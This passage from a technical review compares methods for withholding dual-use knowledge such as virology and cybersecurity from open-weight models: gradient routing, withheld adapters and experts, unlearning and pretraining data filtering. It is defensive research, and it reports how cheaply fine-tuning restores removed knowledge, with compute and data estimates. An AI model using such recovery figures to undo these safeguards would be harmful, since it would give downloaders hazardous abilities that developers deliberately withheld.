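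h(x) = E_core(x) + Σ m_i · E_i(x).

Here E_core is the core, which is always on, E_i is the module for domain i, and m_i is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The label on the text selects the module during training, and the developer decides which modules to keep afterwards. GRAM has no router, unlike a mixture-of-experts model. Deleting a module removes one term from the sum.

The core and the virology module make predictions together on a batch of virology text. Training always updates the module, and it updates the rest of the network, including the attention heads, with a probability called the auxiliary spread, p_as. The shared weights learn from none of the labelled virology text if p_as is 0 and from all of it if p_as is 1.

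On a batch of general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. With a second probability, the core robustness p_cr, one randomly chosen module also contributes to the prediction and learns from it. This trains the core to work both with and without modules.

A third setting controls how often the program draws text from each domain. Text on rare subjects may need extra repetition, since a small module otherwise receives few updates.

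### The compute ratio

Equal differences in loss can represent very different amounts of training, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last. Roland and colleagues therefore express loss as training time. They train an ordinary baseline model on all the data, sensitive domains included, and fit a curve to its loss over time. For any other model,

compute ratio = baseline steps needed to reach that model's loss / baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss.

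Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps, and its virology loss falls to 3.00 at step 10,000, 2.90 at about step 14,000, and 2.80 at the end. A public model with a virology loss of 2.90 has a compute ratio of 14,000 / 20,000 = 0.70, and one with a loss of 3.00 has a ratio of 0.50. A full model that matches the baseline has a ratio of 1, and a better one has a ratio above 1.

A ratio of 0.70 is most useful when compared with the ratio for a filtered model of the same size. It does not mean that a model has 70% of the baseline's virology skill, because even a model trained without any virology papers scores well above zero. Such a model still learns English, scientific style and some biology from general text.

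The team used the ratio to study the two probabilities in a model that was trained on children's stories and from which they could remove some topics. Raising p_as from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, because the core learned from more text. But it also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and from 0.78 to 0.97 after an attempt to recover them.

With p_cr at 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories by itself but only 0.87 with a module switched on, because the modules had never processed general text. Intermediate values gave about 0.93 with or without a module. With p_cr at 1, the core depended on the modules and scored 0.79 without them. A developer planning an open release might therefore prefer a low value, which favours the public model, although the full model would be worse at general work and removal would be slightly less thorough.

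### Tests against filtering, LoRA and MaxEnt

The stories test used models with 26 million parameters and 48 topics, four of them removable. The table gives compute ratios averaged over all the combinations the team tried. The last column shows the ratios after the team fine-tuned each model on 128 short extracts from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
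|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

For filtering, the team trained a separate model for each combination of topics. For LoRA, they trained a base model without the four topics, froze it, and trained one adapter per topic. MaxEnt fine-tunes a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text while preserving its predictions elsewhere. Further fine-tuning almost eliminated this effect. LoRA had the lowest scores on removed topics, but it also performed worst on general stories, so those low scores partly reflect a weaker model.

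In one sample, the prompt began a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home. With the module for alien encounters, the model continued the story with a small, glowing alien. With that module removed, the boy instead saw tiny robots working in the fields.

The more realistic experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. The removable domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised software. Each domain had only about 40 million tokens. A GRAM module was a tenth as wide as the core and had 49 million parameters.

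Deleting GRAM's modules or withholding the LoRA adapters made the model about as weak in the removed domains as filtering did, and general performance stayed close to the baseline's. All three methods were about equally resistant to the team's attempt to recover the missing abilities, whereas fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect. After deletion, the loss rose mainly on technical terms such as "latency" and "fission", and hardly at all on ordinary words.

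GRAM and LoRA each used the compute of one ordinary training run, whereas filtering took five runs to produce five combinations of skills. A developer who wants only one public model and one full model would save less, because filtering would take only two runs.

The advantage grows with the number of module combinations. Four modules allow 16 combinations, and GRAM performed as well in virology with all four modules on as with one. Adding all the LoRA adapters together worsened performance in every domain. GRAM could therefore give virologists one skill and security researchers another, which a tiered language model cannot do with its ordered keys.

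### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data in step with model size and keeping the four domains at 1% of the general text. They retained virology and removed the other three domains. GRAM and LoRA gave results close to those of filtering at every size, and the compute ratios for removed domains fell as the models grew.

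This is probably because small models gain mostly general language ability, which helps on every subject. Larger models learn more specialised knowledge, so they lose more when the specialist text is missing.

The two largest sizes had only one training run each. GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was unexpectedly high, which the team attributes to a change in how they combined gradients from different batches. The compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, so a falling ratio does not mean that a developer's next public model will be less capable in virology than the last one.

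### When half the labels are missing

No developer can label a huge training collection perfectly. To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the training text for a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, so the shared weights were trained on the sensitive part of it. GRAM ran unlabelled text through the core and all four modules, and updated them all.

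With all the modules deleted, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM scored slightly lower than filtering, 0.96 to 0.99.

The proposed explanation is absorption, an idea from Cloud and colleagues. Training on labelled virology papers first makes the virology module good at predicting such text. When an unlabelled virology paper appears, the module activates and already predicts much of it well, which leaves little error for the core to correct. The core therefore learns less from the paper, and most of the new learning happens in the module, which responds strongly to this kind of text. Deleting the module then removes knowledge from both the labelled and the unlabelled papers.

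Some direct evidence supports this. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's hidden states, related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position. Shilov and colleagues switched off all masking in a trained SGTM model, measured the gradients, and found that Spanish text mainly changed the parameters reserved for Spanish. However, the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size cannot fully explain why so little Spanish leaked. Nobody has directly tested whether absorption explains GRAM's result.

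The missing labels were also random, which makes the test easier than real conditions. A classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as informal discussion with few technical terms, and the module may not respond to those either. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question.

The scores of 0.60 and 0.85 were also measured before any attempt to recover the skill, and unlearning can look good at that stage too. The earlier results on forest stories are reassuring because, when labels were missing, gradient routing stayed ahead of filtering after fine-tuning.

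### How much the recovery test proves

In the 800-million-parameter experiment, Roland and colleagues gave the simulated attacker about 0.5 million tokens from each removed domain. The attacker could make up to 200 passes over them and keep the best result. This is a fair test of unlocking, and it showed a clear difference between GRAM and MaxEnt.

The test provides little evidence about a downloader who is willing to teach the model the skill again, and the paper describes its attacker as limited. The test used only 1.3% of the 40 million tokens that the baseline saw in each domain, and the virology papers came from Europe PMC, a public library. By a standard estimate, training a model of this size on all 40 million tokens would take about ten minutes on one H100 processor.

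The same budget makes the trend with size look better than it is. The 0.5 million tokens were more than a fifth of the text in each domain for the smallest model, but about 0.2% for the largest. The larger models recovered less, but they also had much less data relative to what they had missed. A test that increased the attacker's data along with model size would show whether resistance improves.

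GRAM is judged against data filtering, but *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that even leaving data out of training does not by itself ensure that the missing skill will be slow to recover.

The models in GRAM's tests had also been pretrained but, unlike finished commercial models, had not gone through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Instruction tuning changes the shared weights, so it might weaken or strengthen the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since applied gradient routing after pretraining, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but to remove cheating on tasks rather than dual-use knowledge.

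Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text. This usually tracks practical ability, but testing the models directly on laboratory or hacking tasks would be more convincing. Some skills may also overlap too much with general knowledge for any training method to separate them.

These gaps matter more for an open release than for GRAM's main intended use. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents GRAM as a way to switch modules on for trusted deployments, such as a vetted biosecurity laboratory. Anthropic had not applied it to any production model and was unsure whether it ever would. The GRAM paper also suggests deleting the dual-use modules before distributing weights. AE Studio's newsletter *GRAM momentum edition*, sent a few weeks after the paper came out, reports that Dario Amodei cited the research as a promising way to make open-weight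 models safer.

### Withheld adapters and experts

A developer can also build the public model first and add the private skill later as a separate part. The LoRA adapters in GRAM's tests worked this way, and they performed about as well as GRAM when the labels were accurate and users needed one skill at a time. In that case LoRA is simpler, because the developer can publish the base model and then improve the private adapter without changing the public weights. LoRA may be less suitable for a large body of knowledge, since a small adapter can run out of capacity during long training.

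In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) used adapters to control access to an organisation's documents. They trained one adapter for each access group. When a user asks a question, a separate program finds the most relevant adapters among those the user is allowed to access. A hospital could let a cardiologist's questions draw on patient records while keeping those records from the finance office.

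Tests of the system used pages from 21 websites, with each site as a separate access group. The model had to complete pages from its training data, and the tests measured its perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which falls as predictions improve. For Llama-2-7B, perplexity was 2.4 with the right adapter and 15.2 without it. For Mistral-7B, it was 1.9 with the right adapter and 28.2 without it.

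These gaps may overstate the method's effect because, without access, the system used the best remaining adapter, which was trained on a different website and could perform worse than no adapter. The result also concerns recall of particular pages, which is easier to isolate than a broad skill.

In AdapterSwap, whoever runs the model enforces the restriction, so publishing all the adapters would make the restriction ineffective. Keeping the sensitive adapters private would solve this only if the base model lacks the skills they add. Withholding a virology adapter achieves little if the base model was already trained on thousands of virology papers.

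*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to mixture-of-experts models. It is designed to let organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data, and withdraw later. Each organisation starts with the same public model, adds a second expert to every layer, and trains only that expert and its entry in the router. The public expert and the attention heads stay frozen. Because every new expert is trained to work alongside the same public one, the organisations can later combine their experts without training them together.

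One version had a public expert and seven others, totaling 37 billion parameters. The public model alone scored 8.2 on mathematics and 1.1 on programming. With all the experts, the scores rose to 48.5 and 17.2. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

FlexOlmo was not designed to prevent misuse, and Shi and colleagues did not test whether someone could recover a missing expert's skill by fine-tuning. But its structure suits gating, because the shared weights do not change when an organisation trains its expert. However, when the team prompted the combined model with the openings of mathematics documents from its training data, it reproduced 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for the public model alone. An expert trained on confidential laboratory records could therefore reveal some of them to its authorised users.

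### The objection to withholding weights

El Feghali and colleagues object that withheld parameters defeat the purpose of open weights and are hard to distribute securely. They also point out that combining adapters complicates a hosted service.

The objection about openness is right in one respect, since outside researchers cannot study a module they do not have. They cannot study a TLM's private configuration without the key either, because they cannot run it even though they have all its weights.

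The practical objections are stronger. A GRAM module for the 5-billion-parameter model has about 351 million parameters, or roughly 0.7 GB. Each FlexOlmo expert has more than 4 billion, or almost 9 GB. Both are far larger than a TLM key but much smaller than the model itself. GRAM modules also do not need separate adapter software.

In return, a downloader cannot unlock the withheld skill, because the developer never released the module that contains it. The downloader has to teach the model the skill again. With a TLM, a new method of searching for the right arrangement could expose every copy at once.

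That reply holds fully only if the published weights never learned the skill. Adapters and experts trained beside a frozen public model meet this condition, as long as the public model's own training data didn't cover the skill. GRAM did not quite meet it in the main experiment. With p_as at 0.5, the shared weights, which a developer would publish, learned from about half of the virology batches. The recovery tests found little sign of the skill in those weights, but the tests were small. Setting p_as to 0 would be safer for an irreversible release. In the stories test, that lowered the general compute ratio from 0.94 at the chosen setting to 0.90.

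## Moving knowledge out of a finished model before release

A developer who already has a trained model would have to repeat pretraining to use GRAM or SGTM, so a method that works on the finished model would take far less compute.

Methods of that kind have a poor record. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested several for the AI company Reflection on models of up to 8 billion parameters, using harmless targets such as geography and the programming language Perl. No single method managed to remove its target, spare neighbouring skills and withstand fine-tuning. Unlearning with RMU in a single layer of Qwen3-8B came fairly close. All five runs removed enough Perl ability while keeping damage to Python, Bash and general text within set limits, but training on eight examples then restored at least half of the Perl ability each model had lost. When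 the researchers applied RMU to all 36 layers, three of five runs damaged Bash ability before reaching the target for Perl.

REX (Relocating into Removable EXperts) adds new experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model, tries to concentrate in them the hazardous knowledge that pretraining has scattered through the network, and deletes them before release. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* in October.

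### How REX works

1. The developer counts how often the router picks each expert on hazardous text and on ordinary text. In every layer, the developer copies the eight experts with the largest difference, along with the router weights that score them.
2. The developer weakens the eight originals by multiplying them by a fixed factor, between 0.3 and 0.7 depending on the model and subject.
3. Training continues on both kinds of text, with rules about which experts each kind may change. Two extra losses teach the router to send hazardous text to the copies and ordinary text elsewhere.
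4. The developer removes the copies from the model and stores them.
5. A light round of RMU scrambles the remaining experts' response to hazardous text.
6. The developer puts the copies back, trains the whole model to follow instructions, and removes them again. The version with the copies is the full model, and the version without them is the public model.

The count in step 1 uses a difference because some experts handle many tokens on every subject. REX would select an expert that handles 6% of biology tokens and 1% of all others over one that handles 12% and 11%. Step 2 weakens the original experts without setting them to zero, because at full strength they would compete with their copies for hazardous text, and zeroing them would badly damage general ability.

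The masking rule in step 3 is:

hazardous text: update the copies and the router

ordinary text: update the originals and the router, with the copies switched off

All other weights, including the attention heads, stay frozen. To switch the copies off, the training program sets their router scores to minus infinity before the router picks eight experts for a token. As in SGTM, the rest of the network learns to work without the copies. The originals still hold hazardous knowledge, but no training reinforces it, so it should fade, as unreinforced knowledge usually does when a model trains on something else.

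In four of the six experiments, including the best-known one on Qwen3.5 and biology, Jin and colleagues set the copies' learning rate to zero during this step, so hazardous text changed only the router. "Relocation" overstates what happened in those runs, because the copies already held the originals' knowledge and learned nothing more. The training redirected hazardous text to the copies and let the originals drift.

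One of the two routing losses controls how much weight the copies receive. Let z be their average share of the expert weight in a batch of text. With the settings for Qwen3.5, the loss is

6 · max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text

1 · max(0, z − 0.02) on ordinary text.

When the copies get more than 75% of the weight on a batch of biology text, there is no penalty. At 60%, they fall short by 0.15, which adds 6 × 0.15 = 0.9 to the loss.

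Limiting the weight on ordinary text is not quite enough, because a copy takes part in the calculation whenever it is among the eight top-scoring experts, even if its weight is tiny. The other loss therefore acts on the ranking. If c is the highest score of any copy and s is the eighth-highest score among the originals, it is

max(0, 0.1 − (s − c)), averaged over ordinary text.

It falls to zero once the best copy scores at least 0.1 below the cutoff. The full model needs this training because the copies stay on when people use it.

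The router only partly learned the separation. The copies' share of the routing weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76% on biology text and from 15–22% to 35–47% on cybersecurity text. On ordinary text, the target was at most 2%, but the copies still received 20.2% in one biology experiment.

During the cleanup in step 5, REX freezes the router and changes only expert blocks in three early layers. If the router could change, unlearning might steer it away from the experts that store the knowledge and leave that knowledge intact. *GRIP* (2026), a paper on unlearning in mixture-of-experts models, describes this problem.

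For biology on Qwen3.5, step 3 used 164 million tokens of hazardous text and 109 million of ordinary text, a tiny amount compared with pretraining.

### What the public models lost

Jin and colleagues applied REX to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, once for biology and once for cybersecurity. The three models are not fully independent, since Intern-S2 continues Qwen3.5's pretraining, according to InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview* model card. All three were already public, so anyone who wants the missing knowledge can download the originals. REX could protect only a model whose original weights had never left the developer.

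The table gives results before the instruction training in step 6. The full and public models in each row differ only in the copies.

| Model and subject | WMDP, original | WMDP, full model | WMDP, public model | MMLU, original | MMLU, full model | MMLU, public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 80.8% | 32.4% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 61.9% | 29.6% | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.0% |
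| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 71.0% | 33.6% | 74.3% | 72.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 57.6% | 46.5% | 28.2% | 82.4% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 58.9% | 52.8% | 26.3% | 85.0% | 84.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 50.8% | 38.9% | 29.4% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 71.9% |

On Qwen3.5, removing the copies lowers the biology score by 48.4 points and MMLU by only 2.9. The resulting MMLU score is 5.2 points below that of the original model, which a developer would otherwise release. Mathematics dropped much more on Gemma 4. The public version without cybersecurity solved 53.6% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 71.4% for the original, although later instruction training raised this to 69.9%.

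The full models had also lost some of the skill that authorised users would want, and the largest loss was Intern-S2's in biology. Instruction training recovered much of this skill. The remaining loss was modest, with the six full models scoring between 2.3 and 6.0 points below an original model given the same training.

Jin and colleagues' own tests suggest that much of the hazardous knowledge is still in the public model, although they take the 48.4-point gap as evidence that the copies store it. Without the RMU cleanup, the excised Qwen3.5 scored 62.9%, so excision and the training before it account for only about 20 points of the fall from 83.2%, and the cleanup accounts for the other 30. The copies can reverse both losses at once, probably because they let biology text bypass the scrambled experts in the early layers, so that later layers receive a usable signal and can apply whatever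 knowledge they still hold.

A control experiment confirms that the choice of experts matters. Starting from Intern-S2 with the biology copies attached and no cleanup, the team removed eight randomly chosen original experts from each layer. The WMDP score averaged 78.9% over five random draws, almost unchanged from 79.4%, whereas removing the eight copies lowered it to 64.3%. MMLU was about 82% in both cases. This control is easy to pass because most of the 256 experts in a layer contribute little to biology performance. A harder control would take the original model and remove the experts that biology text activates most. If that worked nearly as well, most of the elaborate training would be unnecessary.

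In the same setting, the team tested how much each part of the training contributes. When they trained with only the rule about which experts each kind of text may update, the excised model scored 68.4%, about four points higher than when they also used the switch-off and the routing losses. When they left out only the switch-off, it scored 65.9%, which is 1.6 points higher than with the full training, but a difference that small could easily be chance in a test of this size.

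### Training before delivery and after download

Unlearning often fails when someone trains the model further, even on harmless text. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) fine-tuned an RMU version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ordinary web pages. Its WMDP biology score rose from 10.8% to 72.0%, slightly above the original model's 71.0%.

Jin and colleagues ran a similar test with 250 million tokens of instruction data, after removing the life-science parts. RMU on its own again failed in biology, where scores rose from 44.1% to 78.3% for Qwen3.5, from 37.4% to 82.0% for Intern-S2, and from 29.2% to 60.8% for Gemma 4. Cybersecurity scores rebounded less, from 27.5% to 40.6% for Qwen3.5, from 35.7% to 51.2% for Intern-S2, and from 26.8% to 35.7% for Gemma 4.

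In the REX paper, fine-tuning the public Qwen3.5 model directly, as a downloader would, raised its score from 32.4% to 63.0%. The paper's headline result is a smaller rise, from 32.4% to 42.8%, but in that run the developer trained the full model with the copies attached and removed them afterwards. A downloader cannot do this because the developer withholds the copies.

| Model and subject | Excision alone | Excision and cleanup | The same model after fine-tuning | Trained with copies, then excised |
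|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 43.2% | 28.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 45.1% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 48.1% | 29.4% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

In biology, fine-tuning returned Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 almost exactly to their scores after excision alone. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid the effect of the cleanup but not that of the excision. However, nobody fine-tuned the models that had only undergone excision. If their scores would have risen too, the cleanup was still having some effect. It clearly was on Gemma 4, which scored 14.5 points lower after excision, cleanup and fine-tuning than after excision alone.

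A further set of runs gives a better estimate of how much the cleanup and excision each contributed. The team applied the same cleanup to the original models, without copies or excision, and gave them the same fine-tuning. In biology, these models scored 4 to 7 points lower than original models given the fine-tuning alone. Adding excision lowered scores by about another 16 points on all three models. In cybersecurity, the cleanup lowered scores by 12 to 14 points and excision by 2 to 9. Excision had almost no effect on Gemma 4's cybersecurity score. So most of the reduction that remained after fine-tuning came from excision in biology and from the cleanup in cybersecurity.

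One possible reason is that the copies received a smaller share of cybersecurity text than of biology text, so excision had less to remove. The hazardous cybersecurity collection is much smaller than the biology one, and the router training used only 7 million tokens of it.

The paper's comparison with older methods is uneven because it fine-tunes the unlearned models directly but trains REX with the copies attached, which helps REX. REX still does well when every public model gets the same treatment. Its biology scores, where lower is better, were 63.0%, 64.6% and 55.7% on the three models. The best of the nine unlearning methods on each model, excluding those that severely damaged its general abilities, scored 76.0%, 75.6% and 60.8%. In cybersecurity, REX was more than four points better than the best unlearning method on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 and level with it on Gemma 4.

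That is a real advance over unlearning, but at 63.0%, the public model still had about two-thirds of the original's lead over random guessing after fine-tuning. Recovering this much required no biology data and little compute. Qwen3.5 uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, so by a standard estimate the fine-tuning took about three H100-hours, although the model is too large to train in full on a single H100. Someone adapting the model to their own work could restore the knowledge by accident.

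Developers have to teach the model to follow instructions anyway, so training with the copies attached is still worthwhile. It left the public model 10 to 20 points lower in biology than fine-tuning after excision did, and 2 to 9 points lower in cybersecurity. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the router, which sends related text to the copies, so that what the model learns from it is removed with them. That may be only part of the reason, since the data contained no life-science sets. With the copies attached, biology-like text can bypass the scrambled experts, so training is less likely to repair them.

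The last column shows the model that people would download, which nobody has fine-tuned further. Its low score depends on the same cleanup that failed in the direct test. Ordinary fine-tuning by a downloader might well raise the Qwen3.5 version's score from 42.8% towards 63%.

### No test with hazardous data

The REX paper reports no run that fine-tunes a public model on hazardous text, which is the first thing a downloader who wants the withheld ability would try. Its experiments therefore show how much knowledge returns by itself, but not how much text someone would need to restore the rest. The SGTM paper measured that amount for a much smaller model. The same measurement on REX would show whether the public model has to relearn the subject after excision or only needs a few connections repaired. It is also unknown how much a downloader could recover from the originals of the copied experts,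 which remain in the public model in weakened form.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) applied the stricter test to another treatment for finished models. They trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it to match the predictions of a model that had never been trained on Korean. The two models' outputs became almost indistinguishable, but the model originally trained on Korean relearned it much faster than the other model learned it.

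Their remedy, called UNDO, damages the weights on purpose. It takes an unlearned model with weights θ, mixes in random noise N, and trains the result to imitate the unlearned model:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N.

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. More damage removes more hidden knowledge but takes more training to repair. At the strongest setting, in tests with Korean and arithmetic, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and needed 60–80% as much compute. REX needs far less compute than UNDO, but Jin and colleagues have not shown comparable resistance. A developer about to release a dangerous model might reasonably prefer UNDO despite the extra compute, if it works as well on full-size models.

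REX's evaluation is also limited because its hazardous-knowledge scores all come from WMDP's multiple-choice questions. When Proud and Fram applied RMU to a late layer of two Qwen3 models, the models' accuracy at ranking possible completions of geography facts fell to 47–60%. The same models still identified the right answer every time when asked a yes-or-no question about each candidate. The public REX models may likewise retain more hazardous knowledge than their WMDP scores indicate.

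### Losses in neighbouring subjects

Hazardous biology shares much of its content with ordinary biology and medicine, and REX removed a good deal of both. The average MMLU score hides this because only 15% of the questions cover biology and health. Only 3% cover the computer-science subjects closest to cybersecurity. The table separates these subjects from the rest.

| Model and withheld subject | Neighbouring subjects, original | After excision and cleanup | After instruction training | Other subjects, original | Other subjects, after instruction training |
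|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 86.9% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 81.7% | 79.7% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 88.7% | 68.2% | 76.8% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 81.5% | 59.8% | 66.5% | 73.1% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3.5, cyber | 81.8% | 58.5% | 65.3% | 82.5% | 81.8% |
| Intern-S2, cyber | 87.4% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 85.0% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 4, cyber | 69.7% | 47.3% | 59.2% | 74.5% | 73.8% |

After excision and cleanup, Qwen3.5 got about a third of the biology and health questions wrong, compared with 13% before. Instruction training with the copies attached recovered some of the loss, but the final public model still made about twice as many mistakes as the original, a difference that a medical student or a clinic would notice. The paper mostly discusses biology, but the computer-science losses are just as serious for a model that people expect to help with programming.

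The cleanup alone does much less of this damage. On Intern-S2, it left the biology and health score at 85.8%, while the full procedure lowered it to 68.2%. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the cleanup only suppresses answers to hazardous questions, whereas excision also removes the surrounding knowledge. If so, part of the lasting fall in WMDP scores comes from losing general biology knowledge required to answer the hazardous questions. The eight copied experts in each layer were chosen by how much more they were used for biology text than for other text, a measure that doesn't distinguish dangerous techniques from the textbook knowledge around them.

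## Leaving the skill out of the public model's training data

REX leaves hazardous knowledge in the public model because that model learned it during pretraining. Data filtering avoids this problem by removing documents or tokens about the hazardous subject before training.

To use filtering as a gate, the developer also trains a full model on the unfiltered data, which roughly doubles the cost of pretraining if both models start from scratch.

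### Filtering whole documents

The largest public test comes from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and tried to keep out the knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test. Their filter has two stages:

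1. A language model read 15,231 papers on hazardous biology and listed their technical terms. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly". A simple program searched about 410 million training documents and passed any that contained fewer than two of these terms, which was 92% of them.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read each flagged document and rejected it if its hazard score was above a cutoff.

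The strong filter skips the second stage and removes everything the word list flags. The weak filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but uses the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contain extra scientific text. Even with the classifier running throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

| Filter | Documents removed, first stage of training | Documents removed, last stage | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU |
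|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

In the version without options, the researchers give the model only the question and check which answer it assigns the highest probability. The filtered models score close to chance on this version. On the multiple-choice version, they score about half as far above chance as the unfiltered model, even though the team had dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. Such shortcuts are common in WMDP. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full biology set, so middling scores on that set call for caution.

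Most of the removed text was probably harmless. The word list caught 98% of hazardous documents in testing, but in one test more than half of what it flagged was not hazardous. When the team used the classifier throughout with a cutoff of 0.5, it removed only 0.9% of documents from the first stage of training. The models still performed well without the harmless text, and EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same work, concludes that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

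Anthropic's version had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) tests six ways of identifying text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and chooses a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. Filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the model's lead over random guessing, with no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge. The unfiltered model scored so low that this is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a capable one. The paper does not report how much text was removed, and it leaves to future work whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

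Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the best of the six classifiers at sorting test documents. But using it as a second check on the small model's choices produced the least successful filter, which slightly raised the hazardous score. The test documents were synthetic, and real web pages may have been different enough to make Claude less accurate. A classifier's accuracy on a convenient test set is therefore a weak guide to how well the filtered model will turn out.

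### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents discards useful text when a long article has one hazardous paragraph, and it misses short hazardous passages in documents that are otherwise harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while preserving biology.

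Nobody has a large collection of text with every medical token marked, so the researchers made one. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject, and found 600 medical features in Gemma 2 9B. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter". Labelling an entire training collection this way would take too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token because it needs that context to distinguish, for example, a biological virus from a computer virus.

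Their gentler method, masking, leaves the medical tokens in the text but does not train the model to predict them. The loss becomes

L = −Σ m_t · log p( x_t | earlier tokens ),

where x_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 0 if that token is medical and 1 if it is not. The model still reads the medical words and may learn something from them as context for the next harmless word. The stricter method, removal, also replaces them with a meaningless placeholder.

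Medical tokens were thinly spread, and only about 23% of documents had none. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less harm to the model's biology ability than filtering whole documents.

They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally badly on medical text. At the largest size, it would need about one-thirtieth of the filtered model's compute for document filtering, and one seven-thousandth for token removal. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as in the tests of GRAM. These ratios are not comparable with GRAM's, which measure progress within one training run and concern much narrower subjects.

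The 1.8-billion-parameter models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking named bullying and social media as causes. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on scores in subjects less related to medicine.

A public model that answers medical questions this badly should decline them, but developers had some reason to fear that a model ignorant of a subject could not learn to recognise it. Token removal avoided this problem. After the same refusal training, the token-filtered model declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model struggled to distinguish medical questions from ordinary requests.

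When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its cutoff and discarding more text, but the model then learns other things somewhat less well.

### Training the content back in

To avoid a second full training run, Rathi and Radford suggest training the filtered model first, then training a copy further on the withheld material to make the version for trusted users. They were writing about closed models, where both versions stay on the company's servers, but the same procedure would suit an open release.

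Their evidence is indirect. They varied when filtering began and found that starting 40% of the way through training made filtering about ten times less effective. They infer that most of the benefit comes from filtering early, so adding the material back at the end would be reasonably efficient for a developer but still expensive for an adversary. They did not train a model this way and compare it with one that had seen all the material from the start.

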